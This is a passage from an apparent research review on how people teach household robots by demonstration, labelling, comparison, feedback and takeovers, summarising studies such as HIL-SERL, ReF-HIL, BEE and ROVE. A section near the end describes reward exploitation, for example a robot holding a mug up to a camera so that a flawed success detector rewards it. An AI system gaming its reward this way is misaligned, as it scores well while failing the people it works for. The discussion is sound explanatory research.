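People made more mistakes with the other two methods. With labelling, three people gave too few examples for the software to predict anything, and several made corrections so late that the software attached them to the wrong situation. With hand guidance, many moved both arms at once, or taught the robot a false rule such as picking up after every sweep, whether or not there was a bug. An expert needed only two demonstrations, because switching the bugs off and placing them by hand let the software record the right conditions for each movement. A novice could easily have done this, but had no way of knowing it would help.

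Suay also measured whether people who taught more got better results, and whether they could tell how well their robot had learned. The table gives the correlations.

| Method | Amount of teaching and accuracy | Accuracy and the person's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Live scores | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Hand guidance | 0.48 | −0.35 |
| Labelling | 0.64 | 0.39 |

Suay takes the correlation of 0.64 to mean that people's examples account for 64% of the improvement in accuracy. The usual calculation squares the correlation, which gives 41% of the variation. Some people may also have given more examples because they understood the method better. The negative figure for hand guidance is less strange given that people cared about how many bugs the robot caught, while the accuracy measure mostly rewarded waiting. In their written comments, participants most often asked to know what the robot was sensing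 and what it had understood, and to be able to talk to it.

The study's results favour showing over judging overall, but its form of showing was unusually easy. Choosing one of three actions on a screen takes no skill with the robot, but a person can't label the movement of a seven-jointed arm that way.

### Labelling a movement instead of making it

In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), people had to answer with a continuous movement, and labelling did worse. Ten Berkeley students who knew robotics but not the learning methods taught a real arm that could rotate and extend. The arm had to push one of four blocks until its centre was at least 10 cm from the centres of the others.

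Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more and, separately, labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts, as DAgger requires. To label an attempt, they watched a video of it at half speed and used a mouse to indicate how the arm should have moved. Laskey and colleagues trained one neural network on all 60 demonstrations and another on the first 20 plus the 40 labelled attempts, then tested each on 30 new layouts. The robot succeeded about 60% of the time when trained on demonstrations alone and about 40% when trained partly on labelled attempts.

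Random labeling errors don't explain the gap. In 100 simulated grid worlds with a flexible enough policy, the two approaches did equally well, even when the simulated teacher gave a random label 30% of the time. To test whether people label the way they steer, Laskey and colleagues asked five of the students to steer the arm through five more demonstrations and then label the same runs with the mouse. The correlation between the two sets of movements was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extension.

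The robot's early attempts may also have contributed to the problem by taking it into awkward positions from which it would have had to back out or turn sharply, manoeuvres that are harder to learn. The networks trained with labelled attempts did make larger errors on held-out data, 3.4 mm per movement compared with 2.1 mm, but the experiment can't separate this effect from that of the poor labels. Either way, the students still couldn't reliably say what they would have done, even though they were more familiar with robots than most householders are.

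Takeovers are one solution, because the person steers and sees the result. Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021), in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, tried another, which is to leave the labelling as it is and correct the labels afterwards. Their method, MIND MELD, assumes that each person errs in a consistent way. Some turn the wheel too far, for example, and some turn it too late. In outline:

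corrected label = person's label − predicted error

A neural network predicts the error from the person's labels just before and after that moment, together with a short list of numbers, w, that describes the person's habits. Suppose someone turns the wheel by 1.5 units where 1.0 would be right. If they do this consistently, the network should learn to turn their next 0.6 into 0.4. During training, the software adjusts both the network and w to reduce

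loss = (predicted error − actual error)² + (w estimated from the labels − w)²

The second term keeps w tied to the way the person labels, so that it describes their habits.

To train the network, 34 people with an average age of 28 labelled twelve recorded simulator drives by turning a steering wheel that did not control the car. A planning program supplied the correct steering for each moment. On a drive held back from training, MIND MELD improved people's labels by 63%. The numbers the network learned for each person correlated with how far they over- or understeered (−0.69) and how early or late they steered (0.70). They had no significant correlation with driving or video game experience, though with 34 people a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant.

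Schrum and colleagues measured only the labels and left training a policy on them to future work. Their method also needs practice tasks with a known right answer, and it treats any consistent departure from that answer as an error, even if the person intends it, as in their example of a driver who prefers the scenic route. The software could likewise mistake someone who always swings the mug wide of the laptop on purpose for someone who oversteers.

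Practice may also help non-experts teach better, but the evidence for it is indirect. Laskey's and Schrum's participants practised before the experiments began, so we can't tell from their results how much the practice helped. Suay expected people to improve at hand guidance through trial and error, and those who demonstrated more often ended up with more accurate policies (a correlation of 0.48). The software did not accumulate demonstrations, so the correlation may partly reflect growing skill. But the accuracy measure gave so much credit for standing still that it is a poor indicator of skill. Zhu, Sun and Howard found a 79% improvement after training novices in how to teach, which is better evidence for instruction than for practice.

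Poor demonstrations can also be a useful starting point. In a simulated soccer game, Suay had three players of differing skill control the passing for 20 rounds each, which took one of them less than three minutes. A learning program that started from any of the three players' recordings and then practised ended up better than one that started from nothing.

### Physical effort and mental effort

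The clearest evidence that judging is easier is about physical effort. Merker and colleagues asked people to fill in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, after answering comparisons about a robot carrying coffee. They compared the responses with those from an earlier study, in which people had corrected the robot by moving its arm.

| Measure | Answering comparisons | Moving the arm | Significant difference? |
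|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | Yes |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | No |
| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | No |

The overall score is the average of six ratings, including physical demand, which accounts for 4.7 of the 6.8 points between the groups. The remaining 2.1-point difference is small and could easily be due to chance. But with only 12 people in each group, the study could also have missed a real difference in mental effort, in either direction.

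The two groups were also different people, and one watched simulated clips on a screen while the other handled a real arm. The comparison group's scores come from the conditions in which the software told people what to look for, which were less tiring. So the result supports only the narrow claim that choosing between clips is much less physical work than moving an arm. This is consistent with the two 15-person studies of DemPref and the unified method, in which participants did not find the method with comparisons easier to use overall.

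### Asking about what the demonstrations left unclear

Merker and colleagues' main aim was to get more out of each comparison. DemPref can spend its first questions undoing mistakes in the demonstrations, such as a mug carried too close to a guest. Merker and colleagues' method tries to avoid this:

1. Software estimates the reward weights from the demonstrations, along with how uncertain each weight is.
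2. It sorts the features into those the person controlled carefully, those they neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. It finds the neglected ones from statistical patterns in the demonstrations. A language model that has read the task description picks out the irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple on the table.
3. It keeps the estimates for the first group, discards those for the neglected features so that any weight is possible, and sets the irrelevant weights close to zero.
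4. It chooses comparisons by information gain. Since most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, it tends to pick clips that differ in those.
5. It tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks them to focus on these.

The last step changes what an answer means, so the software has to allow for it. Merker and colleagues add an attention level β for each feature to the Bradley-Terry formula:

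P(clip A) = exp(S_A) / (exp(S_A) + exp(S_B)), where S = sum of β × weight × feature value

Suppose clip A scores 0.8 for distance from the laptop and 0.3 for distance from the guest, clip B scores 0.5 for both, and both weights are 1. With β at 10 for both features, the person picks A 73% of the time. If they follow the instruction and consider only the guest, β for the laptop drops to 0 and they pick B 88% of the time. Software that doesn't account for the instruction would treat these choices as evidence that the laptop hardly matters.

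In simulation, the corrected starting point raised the true reward of the carrying motions the robot rated best by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 set-ups. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a task with two neglected features. The instruction on what to focus on was less reliable. When only one feature was in doubt, it helped at first, but results then got worse because the answers gave no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

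Twelve people with an average age of 24 then answered 80 questions each, trying every combination of the old or corrected starting point, with and without the software's instruction on what to focus on. Both changes significantly improved the recovered reward, and the two together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. With the instruction, people also found the questions easier, understood their purpose better and reported less workload. Changing the starting point alone made no difference to workload.

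However, participants did not significantly prefer any version. One was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without help.

The study is good evidence that better questions make judging easier, but it didn't test the whole method on people. Participants gave no demonstrations, and the researchers told the software which feature to treat as neglected. They also told participants to want the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the person. The study tested whether the software could recover these assigned priorities, but it didn't train a policy from them. Someone who is still working out what they want from a robot may find the same questions harder.

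### When people disagree with the true reward

Cao and colleagues give a reason to distrust the common practice of checking people's answers against the task's true reward. In their window-opening trial, volunteers could see each clip's true total reward, yet the researchers describe comparisons in which most people chose the clip with the lower total. A clip can score well and still look clumsy or indirect to someone watching it. The researchers don't report how often most people chose the lower-scoring clip.

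These answers may not be mistakes. The true reward for this task measures how close the gripper is to the handle and how far the window has moved, but does not penalise jerky or roundabout movement. A householder might reasonably prefer a smoother, more direct movement. A simulated teacher would never prefer a clip for that reason, so results from simulated teachers leave out one thing people can add.

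Hejna and Sadigh's robot learned well when about 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward, and worse below that. Someone who strongly prefers smooth movement could answer every question carefully and still fall below 75%. The agreement rate alone would not show whether their robot would fail at the task or do it more smoothly.

Cao and colleagues trained a policy on the volunteers' answers, but they had asked the volunteers to avoid ties. When two clips were nearly identical, like those that troubled Hejna and Sadigh's participants, the volunteers could only guess or follow the hint. Their 400 answers therefore mix their own preferences, guesses and the true reward in unknown proportions.

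### Prompted and unprompted feedback

The software decides when to ask for a comparison, whereas people give live reactions when they notice something. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) tested whether who initiates the feedback affects what people report. Participants in a virtual-reality workshop sorted crates that a humanoid robot brought and took away, while two other robots moved in the background. They could give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on whether the humanoid robot had kept enough distance from others. One group received a prompt after every third crate the robot delivered to the conveyor belt, and the other could open the same question whenever they liked.

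The 44 participants were staff at a German research institute, aged 25 to 63. Those who received prompts gave more feedback, an average of 9.2 responses compared with 5.2, with no clear increase in workload. But 93% of their responses were positive, compared with 78% for those without prompts. Unprompted feedback also matched how safe people said they had felt, in a questionnaire afterwards, better than prompted feedback. There was weaker evidence that unprompted feedback tracked how close the robot had come to hitting them.

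People who have just had a fright are likely to say so if they can. If they are asked two crates later, they may answer about the uneventful delivery they have just watched. Coroiu and colleagues point out two other possible reasons for the positive answers. The prompt always appeared as the robot completed a delivery, which may have put people in an approving mood. The robot also stopped automatically before any collision, so its distance was always "sufficient" in a literal sense, even when it felt too close. A different prompt might have done better. The size of the advantage is also very uncertain, with an estimate of 1.0 and a 95% interval from 0.13 to 1.9.

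A robot that relies on people to volunteer feedback may get none from some of them. Another four people completed the session without giving any, and the researchers left them out of the analysis, though a household robot would still have to serve people like them. As with the prompted comparisons, no robot learned from this feedback. The experiment therefore shows which answers were more informative, but not whether five good ones would train a better policy than nine bland ones.

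People also differ from the theory in which input they give first. In *Uncovering Patterns in Humans that Teach Robots through Demonstrations and Feedback* (2024), 58 people taught a simulated arm three reaching tasks, with a limited budget for demonstrations and evaluative feedback. They tended to give feedback earlier than demonstrations. Bıyık and colleagues recommend starting with demonstrations, based on a proof in which the later input was comparisons. People may want to see what the robot gets wrong before giving a demonstration, or they may start with whatever takes least effort. The study's results are preliminary and describe how people taught, so they don't establish that this order is worse for the robot.

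Liking a teaching method is different from using it well. In *User Perception of Teachable Robots* (Tarakli and Di Nuovo, 2023), 138 people aged 18 to 26 watched a video in which a researcher taught a small robot with live scores or comparisons, or the robot downloaded a ready-made program. The robot had to get through a maze, move a cube or sort objects. The researchers staged the learning so that the robot performed equally well in every version.

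Viewers rated the robot as more responsive when it learned from live scores than when it downloaded the program. Ratings for comparisons fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. Viewers found scores and comparisons about equally easy to use. They rated both as somewhat easier than the download, but these differences were no longer significant once Tarakli and Di Nuovo corrected for testing several pairs of methods. A download requires no teaching, so a real difference in that direction would be surprising. Viewers may have been rating how appealing or familiar a method looked instead of how much work it would be.

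More extraverted viewers had a higher opinion of the robot that learned from live scores. This could help match teaching methods to people, but testing many traits against many ratings will produce some links by chance. None of the viewers taught a robot or saw a demonstration, so we can't tell from this study whether people prefer judging to showing.

### Who took part

The largest of these studies measured opinions about a video, while those that tested a trained policy had 5, 10 and 31 participants.

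| Study | Participants | What they did | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suay | 31, mostly novices | Taught a real robot with three methods | Trained policies and opinions |
| Laskey and colleagues | 10 students familiar with robotics | Steered a real arm and labelled its attempts | Trained policies |
| Cao and colleagues | 5 volunteers | Compared clips of a simulated arm | Trained policies |
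| Schrum and colleagues | 34 people | Labelled recorded drives | Accuracy of the labels |
| Merker and colleagues | 12 people, plus 12 from an earlier study | Compared simulated clips | Recovered reward and workload |
| Coroiu and colleagues | 44 institute staff | Rated a robot in virtual reality | Feedback, workload and feelings of safety |
| *Uncovering Patterns in Humans that Teach Robots through Demonstrations and Feedback* | 58 people | Taught a simulated arm | Choice of input |
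| Tarakli and Di Nuovo | 138 people | Watched a video of teaching | Opinions |

Small samples are a bigger problem in some of these designs than in others. Laskey's ten students each used both methods, so a skilled student raised both success rates, and the gap between them is fairly trustworthy, at least for students like these. Merker's comparison between judging and moving the arm used different people for each method. If the 12 people in the earlier study happened to be less patient or less strong, their scores would have made moving the arm look harder than it is.

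The wider literature has the same weaknesses. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 in which real people gave feedback to a robot that learned from it, and all 20 measured effects on both the people and the robot. They list ten studies with fewer than 25 participants and five larger ones, and note that even the larger ones did not represent the people who would eventually use the robots. Satisfaction was the most common psychological measure. Only one study measured trust, and only one measured how safe people felt.

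For household robots, the most important gap in these studies is probably the age range of the participants. Suay's oldest participant was 35 and Tarakli and Di Nuovo's was 26, while Merker's participants averaged 24. The one clear advantage of judging in these studies is that it takes less physical effort, which is likely to matter far more to an 80-year-old with arthritis than to a student.

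## What trial and error on the robot costs and gains

Judging takes little effort from the person because the robot does the rest by practising. Practice on a real arm takes time, wears out hardware and can break things, and supporters of direct teaching often give this as their reason for having the robot copy a person instead. The usual reply, also found in the 2026 review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*, is that imitation alone caps a policy at the quality of its demonstrations. But the review also mentions QT-Opt, an early system that learned to grasp from over 580,000 real attempts. At ten seconds each, those attempts would take 67 days of non-stop grasping, which is more than any household would accept.

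### HIL-SERL step by step

HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning) shortens practice by having a person show the robot what to do, both beforehand and along the way. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. An operator steers the robot by remote control for about five minutes, collecting roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of anything else. Software trains a success detector on the camera images.
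2. The operator gives 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration store.
3. The robot practises. It earns 1 when the detector registers success and 0 the rest of the time.
4. When the robot gets stuck or heads for trouble, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse. Software puts the operator's actions in both the demonstration store and a practice store, and the robot's own actions only in the practice store.
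5. Training draws equally from the two stores and regularly sends an updated policy to the robot.

The learning algorithm is off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions the current policy didn't choose, such as the operator's. It estimates the Q-value of each action by moving the estimate towards

target = reward + γ × Q(next situation, the policy's next action)

With a discount factor γ of 0.97, the action that completes the task has a value of 1, the action just before it 0.97, and the action 20 steps before completion 0.54. Training then shifts the policy towards actions with higher Q-values.

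HIL-SERL uses the operator's takeovers as experience rather than copying them as HG-DAgger would, so the policy can drop the operator's method once it finds a better one. Discounting also favours speed. The robot acts ten times a second, so inserting a memory card in 4.8 seconds is worth 0.23 at the start of the attempt, while taking 8.3 seconds is worth 0.08.

HIL-SERL therefore combines direct teaching with a very simple reward model, built from examples that a person sorted into successes and failures. The reward model measures only whether the job is finished, not whether it was done the way someone would like.

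Luo, Xu and colleagues tried the method on seven groups of tasks, including assembling parts of a computer, an IKEA shelf and a car dashboard, flipping an object in a pan, and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Most policies needed 1 to 2.5 hours of training on the robot, but fitting a timing belt took six hours. Each policy succeeded in all 100 test trials. The researchers trained HG-DAgger with the same number of practice attempts and aimed for a similar number of takeovers. The table shows some of the results, with average completion times in brackets.

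| Task | Robot training | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% (8.3 s) | 100% (4.8 s) |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 hours | 95% (7.2 s) | 100% (4.2 s) |
| Fitting a dashboard panel, two arms | 2 hours | 41% (20.3 s) | 100% (8.8 s) |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% (16.1 s) | 100% (13.6 s) |
| Fitting a timing belt, two arms | 6 hours | 2% (9.1 s) | 100% (7.2 s) |

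On average across the ten policies compared, HG-DAgger succeeded in 54% of trials and took 10.2 seconds, while HIL-SERL succeeded in 100% and took 5.6 seconds. With HIL-SERL, the operator's takeovers also became shorter and rarer until none were needed, but with HG-DAgger they did not consistently decline.

Demonstrations and human takeovers both mattered. With neither, the robot never succeeded on any of the three tasks tested this way. With 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, it flipped the object every time, inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never fitted the dashboard panel.

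This is strong evidence that practice can be quick and reasonably safe on a workbench. The low-level controller limited how hard the arm could push, and the computer still booted after the robot assembled it. But the robot often started with the part already in its gripper, and starting positions in the computer tasks varied by only a few centimetres. Luo, Xu and colleagues also did not test the policies in unstructured surroundings. Someone had to watch the practice and, for some tasks, put the objects back.

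### The same method in other laboratories

Other groups have since run HIL-SERL for comparison with their own methods, with very mixed results.

| Who ran HIL-SERL | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Luo, Xu and colleagues, who developed it | 12 tasks and subtasks | 100% |
| Developers of AutoSERL | 6, with fixed starting positions | 100% |
| Developers of PACT | 5 | 10% to 85%, average 58% |
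| Developers of ReF-HIL | 5 | 0% to 17%, average 5% |
| Developers of BEE | 2 longer tasks, one simulated | 0% |

Learning by practice doesn't always beat learning by copying. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest scores on short real-robot tasks. HIL-SERL, which learns by practice, scored 16.7% at pushing a T-shaped block into place, 6.7% at fitting a gear, 1.7% at unscrewing a bottle cap, and 0% at both plugging in a plug and routing two cables. HG-DAgger, which learns by copying, did better on all five tasks, scoring 86.7% with the block and 76.7% with the cap.

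Training time may explain some of the gap. Luo, Wang and colleagues' own method reached 90% success within 18 to 63 minutes, and HIL-SERL might have caught up with longer runs. Researchers testing a new method of their own also have less reason to tune the older one they compare it with. Still, a method that works perfectly for its developers but hardly at all for another robotics laboratory is not ready for a householder to set up.

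Luo, Wang and colleagues think HIL-SERL makes too little use of successful human experience. Its only reward comes at the end, so the early steps of a long task can look worthless for a long time. ReF-HIL sets a floor by separately estimating the value of good human-like actions and penalising the main Q-values when they fall below it. On one cable-routing run, after about five minutes of training, the main Q-values were off by 0.14 on average with the floor and 0.65 without it.

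The other addition keeps the policy close to actions that people have taken in similar situations. The policy can search for higher-scoring actions within that range, but training pulls it back if it goes outside. ReF-HIL reached success rates of 91.7% to 100%, although it did slightly better on the gear task without this constraint.

Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, offer a useful comparison between practising and simply demonstrating more. They clone a policy from 20 demonstrations, freeze it, and train a second network to add small corrections:

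action = cloned action + learned correction

The correction starts at zero, so the robot begins with whatever skill it already has. With practice, this method beat policies cloned from 100 demonstrations, which took 30 to 60 minutes to collect, depending on the task. Twenty demonstrations at the same pace plus the full practice time would take a similar 26 to 57 minutes, but a person spends much of the practice watching the robot instead of steering it.

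### One demonstration and no takeovers

Watching a robot for an hour is tedious, and people get tired. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replace the operator's takeovers with rules based on a single recording. Their system, AutoSERL, works like this:

- A window slides along the demonstrated path as the robot practises. If the gripper strays more than 2 cm from that part of the path, software steers it back, but never to a point it has already passed.
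- If the robot gets stuck near the object, software moves it to a safe point chosen in advance and replays the next part of the demonstration.
- Once the robot completes the task with fewer than ten of these interventions, software switches them off for good.

On six tasks, including inserting plugs, hanging up a spoon and opening a drawer, AutoSERL reached 50 successes out of 50 after 8 to 45 minutes. HIL-SERL reached the same success rate in 6 to 70 minutes, but it used 20 demonstrations and had a person on hand.

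For someone who struggles with remote control, giving one demonstration instead of a hundred would be a relief. However, people still had to label each attempt as a success or failure and choose the recovery points and distance thresholds. Most of the tests also used the same starting position, though the plug task worked with the plug moved by up to 3 cm in each direction. Liu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that one recording isn't enough to recover from many different kinds of failure. For example, a robot that knocks over a mug can't set it upright by replaying the approach.

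### How far past the teacher?

The averages above show that HIL-SERL was faster than policies trained by imitation, but they don't show that it was faster than its operator. Two other results compare the robot with its teacher directly. In one cable-routing run, ReF-HIL's policy took 57 steps, while the shortest of the 20 demonstrations took 61. AutoSERL's policy inserted a plug in 54 steps after a 99-step demonstration, but that demonstration was not optimal, so the gap is less impressive than it looks.

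A robot can outperform its teacher through practice only if training eventually stops tying it to the teacher's behavior. Luo, Wang and colleagues tried penalizing the robot for departing from a reference action learned from human data, even when it stayed within its allowed limits. After about 70 minutes of training on cable routing, the robot succeeded 45% of the time with the penalty and 90% without it, though each figure comes from a single training run. Similarly, when Liu, Yu and colleagues never switched off AutoSERL's interventions, performance on the drawer task peaked and then got worse.

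More demonstrations don't necessarily improve a cloned policy. In Luo, Xu and colleagues' pan-flipping task, cloning succeeded 47% of the time with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200, while trial and error on the robot succeeded 100% of the time.

Software that can pick out the better moments in a teacher's recordings can improve on them without any practice, as Torne and colleagues' robot did, so the teacher's skill does not always limit the robot's. With poor teachers, the more worrying problem is that copying them can make a policy worse than it was before they helped.

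### Which parts of a takeover to trust

In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) used DAgger to train a robot's VLA on an operator's corrections for plugging in a phone charger. Its success rate at the final, delicate part of the task fell from 90% to 63%.

One reason is the unintended learning that Losey and colleagues described. If someone lifts the mug by the same amount whenever it nears the laptop but twists it differently each time, they probably meant the lift. In the phone task, corrections varied in size about three times as much in the arm's least consistent joint as in its most consistent one.

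BEE trains a model to predict how the operator would correct each movement the VLA proposes, and how much that correction would vary in each dimension. It then limits the policy's deviation from the predicted correction:

deviation = average over all dimensions of (policy's action − predicted corrected action)² / spread²

If the spread is 1 for the lift and 3 for the twist, a one-unit departure counts as 1 for the lift and 0.11 for the twist. The robot therefore stays close to the person's movements where they are consistent and relies on its own experience where they aren't. This helps only if the unintended movements vary, so someone who accidentally tilts the mug the same way with every push would still teach the robot to tilt it.

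Across three real tasks and one simulated one, BEE raised the average success rate from 38.8% to 91.2%. During training, the operator controlled 12% of the steps for the phone charger but 65% for aligning a cloth. The VLA had already learned from 200 to 900 demonstrations per task.

HIL-SERL can also overvalue the bad moves a robot makes just before a person takes over. Suppose the robot is about to put the mug on the keyboard, the person takes over, and 20 steps later the mug is on its coaster. HIL-SERL passes credit for the success back along the whole run, so the bad move just before the takeover can get a value of about 0.5. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called PACT to correct this. PACT finds the stretch where progress was slipping and lowers the value of the actions in it if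 the Q-values rank the robot's choice above the person's. Average success on the paper's five tasks rose from 58.0% to 82.5%, and the share of steps under human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%.

Takeovers are even harder on a humanoid. *ROVE* (2026) describes a robot with two dexterous hands and 50 dimensions of movement, which an operator controls with their own body through motion capture and a virtual-reality headset. When the robot is about to fail, the operator has to match its pose before taking over. Even highly skilled operators then hesitated or pulled a hand back before making progress. The policy trained with HG-DAgger copied this behavior, became hesitant, and did worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations.

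ROVE therefore separates the part of a takeover in which the operator is still getting oriented from the part in which they are fixing the problem. It also estimates the value of a situation optimistically. Suppose the same half-wiped whiteboard led once to success in 50 steps, which scores −50, and once to failure, which scores −500. The ordinary average is −275. If the software gives outcomes better than its estimate nine times as much weight as worse ones, the estimate is −95, closer to what a good recovery can achieve. Training then steers the policy towards actions that do better than expected.

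Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, success rose from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster. The way the software divided up each takeover also affected success. In one setting, success fell from 65% to 50% when the software treated the operator's work as recovery from the moment they took control, although each figure comes from only 20 trials.

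### Practice for large pretrained policies

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has brought the combination of takeovers and practice closest to everyday use. Its November 2025 announcement of a VLA called π∗0.6 compares the training to how a person learns to assemble boxes. A teacher shows the learner the basics and then coaches them through their mistakes, and the learner then practises until the task becomes second nature.

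RECAP trains a value function alongside the VLA and uses it to label actions as better or worse than expected. The VLA gets this label as an extra input, so it can learn from demonstrations, takeovers and its own attempts, both good and bad. When it runs, it then produces the "better" kind of action. According to *π∗0.6: a VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), RECAP more than doubled the work done per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso.

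That is evidence that policies trained by practice can work outside a laboratory. It is weaker evidence that a robot could practise in someone's home, because a robot that can work in a home may not be able to learn there.

Several of the same researchers followed it with RL Token, which leaves the VLA unchanged and trains a small policy to adjust the movements the VLA outputs. BEE builds on this design. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, BEE reached 91.2%, while their own version of RL Token averaged 57.5% with the same amount of robot data. On the phone task, their version of RL Token needed about three times as much data to reach 96.7%.

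### When the robot exploits its reward

A robot that practises gets better at whatever its reward measures. If the reward is wrong somewhere, the robot is likely to learn behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. This is called reward exploitation, or reward hacking.

Suppose a success detector uses one camera to judge whether a mug is on its coaster. From that angle, a mug held in the air just in front of the coaster looks the same as one standing on it. Putting the mug down properly takes six seconds, while holding it up to the camera takes two. At ten actions a second and with a discount factor γ of 0.97, a success reward of 1 is worth 0.16 for putting the mug down and 0.54 for holding it up. Training will therefore favour holding the mug up, even if the robot is able to put it down properly.

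High accuracy on test images offers limited protection against a robot exploiting a detector's mistakes. HIL-SERL's detectors were generally more than 95% accurate, but a practising robot doesn't visit situations at random. If a mistake gives a high reward, the policy will return to it repeatedly. Luo, Xu and colleagues collected extra examples when needed to correct such mistakes. An operator who is watching can also notice the problem, a check that unattended practice lacks.

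Some shortcuts complete the task in an unwanted way. In one of Iavorskaia and colleagues' tasks, the robot had to fit a lid into an opening one edge at a time. Pushing the lid straight through counted as a failure because it could damage the parts. A detector that checked only whether the lid was in at the end might well have rewarded that push.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in a position paper, *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, that a reward model must be able to recognise bad behaviour to mark it down. In one prompt, they ask a vision-language model to score images of a robot from 0 to 100, taking the user's preferences and unsafe behaviour into account. The prompt can include example behaviours with known scores, as well as descriptions of particular failures and a warning not to assume that any of them happened.

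*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, finds that most reward models are trained mainly on successful demonstrations and artificial failures, such as Robometer's rewound videos, with few real failures. A rewound video can show a mug moving away from its coaster, but not coffee spilling into a keyboard. Vision-language models detect a dropped object far more often than one delivered to the wrong place, and larger versions of a model do little better than smaller ones.

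Improving a reward model requires bad examples, which someone has to produce. This is harmless in simulation, but people won't repeatedly pour coffee over a real laptop to get them. Practising with an empty mug is safer, but it produces no examples of spills.

A robot can learn from near misses if someone takes over in time, because the takeover marks the moment when something was about to go wrong. Res-HIL penalizes the last few actions before a takeover, with the largest penalty closest to it. ReF-HIL lets the operator mark a situation as beyond rescue, and software then directly lowers the value assigned to it. ROVE adds videos of people doing the task, which include mistakes and recoveries that are rare in the robot's own data.

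### Who was at the controls

None of these studies reports a trial with non-experts, and the people who took part were mostly either skilled operators or not described. Physical Intelligence used "expert teleoperated interventions", and ROVE's motion-capture operators were highly skilled. Luo, Xu and colleagues don't identify HIL-SERL's operators, but two of the paper's four authors carried out much of the experimental work. The papers on ReF-HIL and BEE give no background for their operators either, and Zhao and colleagues leave training with several operators to future work. AutoSERL needs no operator during practice, but Liu, Yu and colleagues don't describe the person who gave the demonstration.

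The robot's own practice may help novices more than it helps experts. Luo, Xu and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work suggesting that reinforcement learning's advantage over DAgger grows as the person's corrections get worse. A householder's clumsy takeover would at least get the robot out of trouble, and the robot could then find a smoother way by itself.

Using HIL-SERL well takes some skill, though. Luo, Xu and colleagues advise operators to make short, specific corrections and then let the robot explore. They warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because early in training this inflates the Q-values and can make learning unstable. A novice who sees the mug heading for the laptop is quite likely to think it helps to grab the controls and carry the mug all the way to the coaster.
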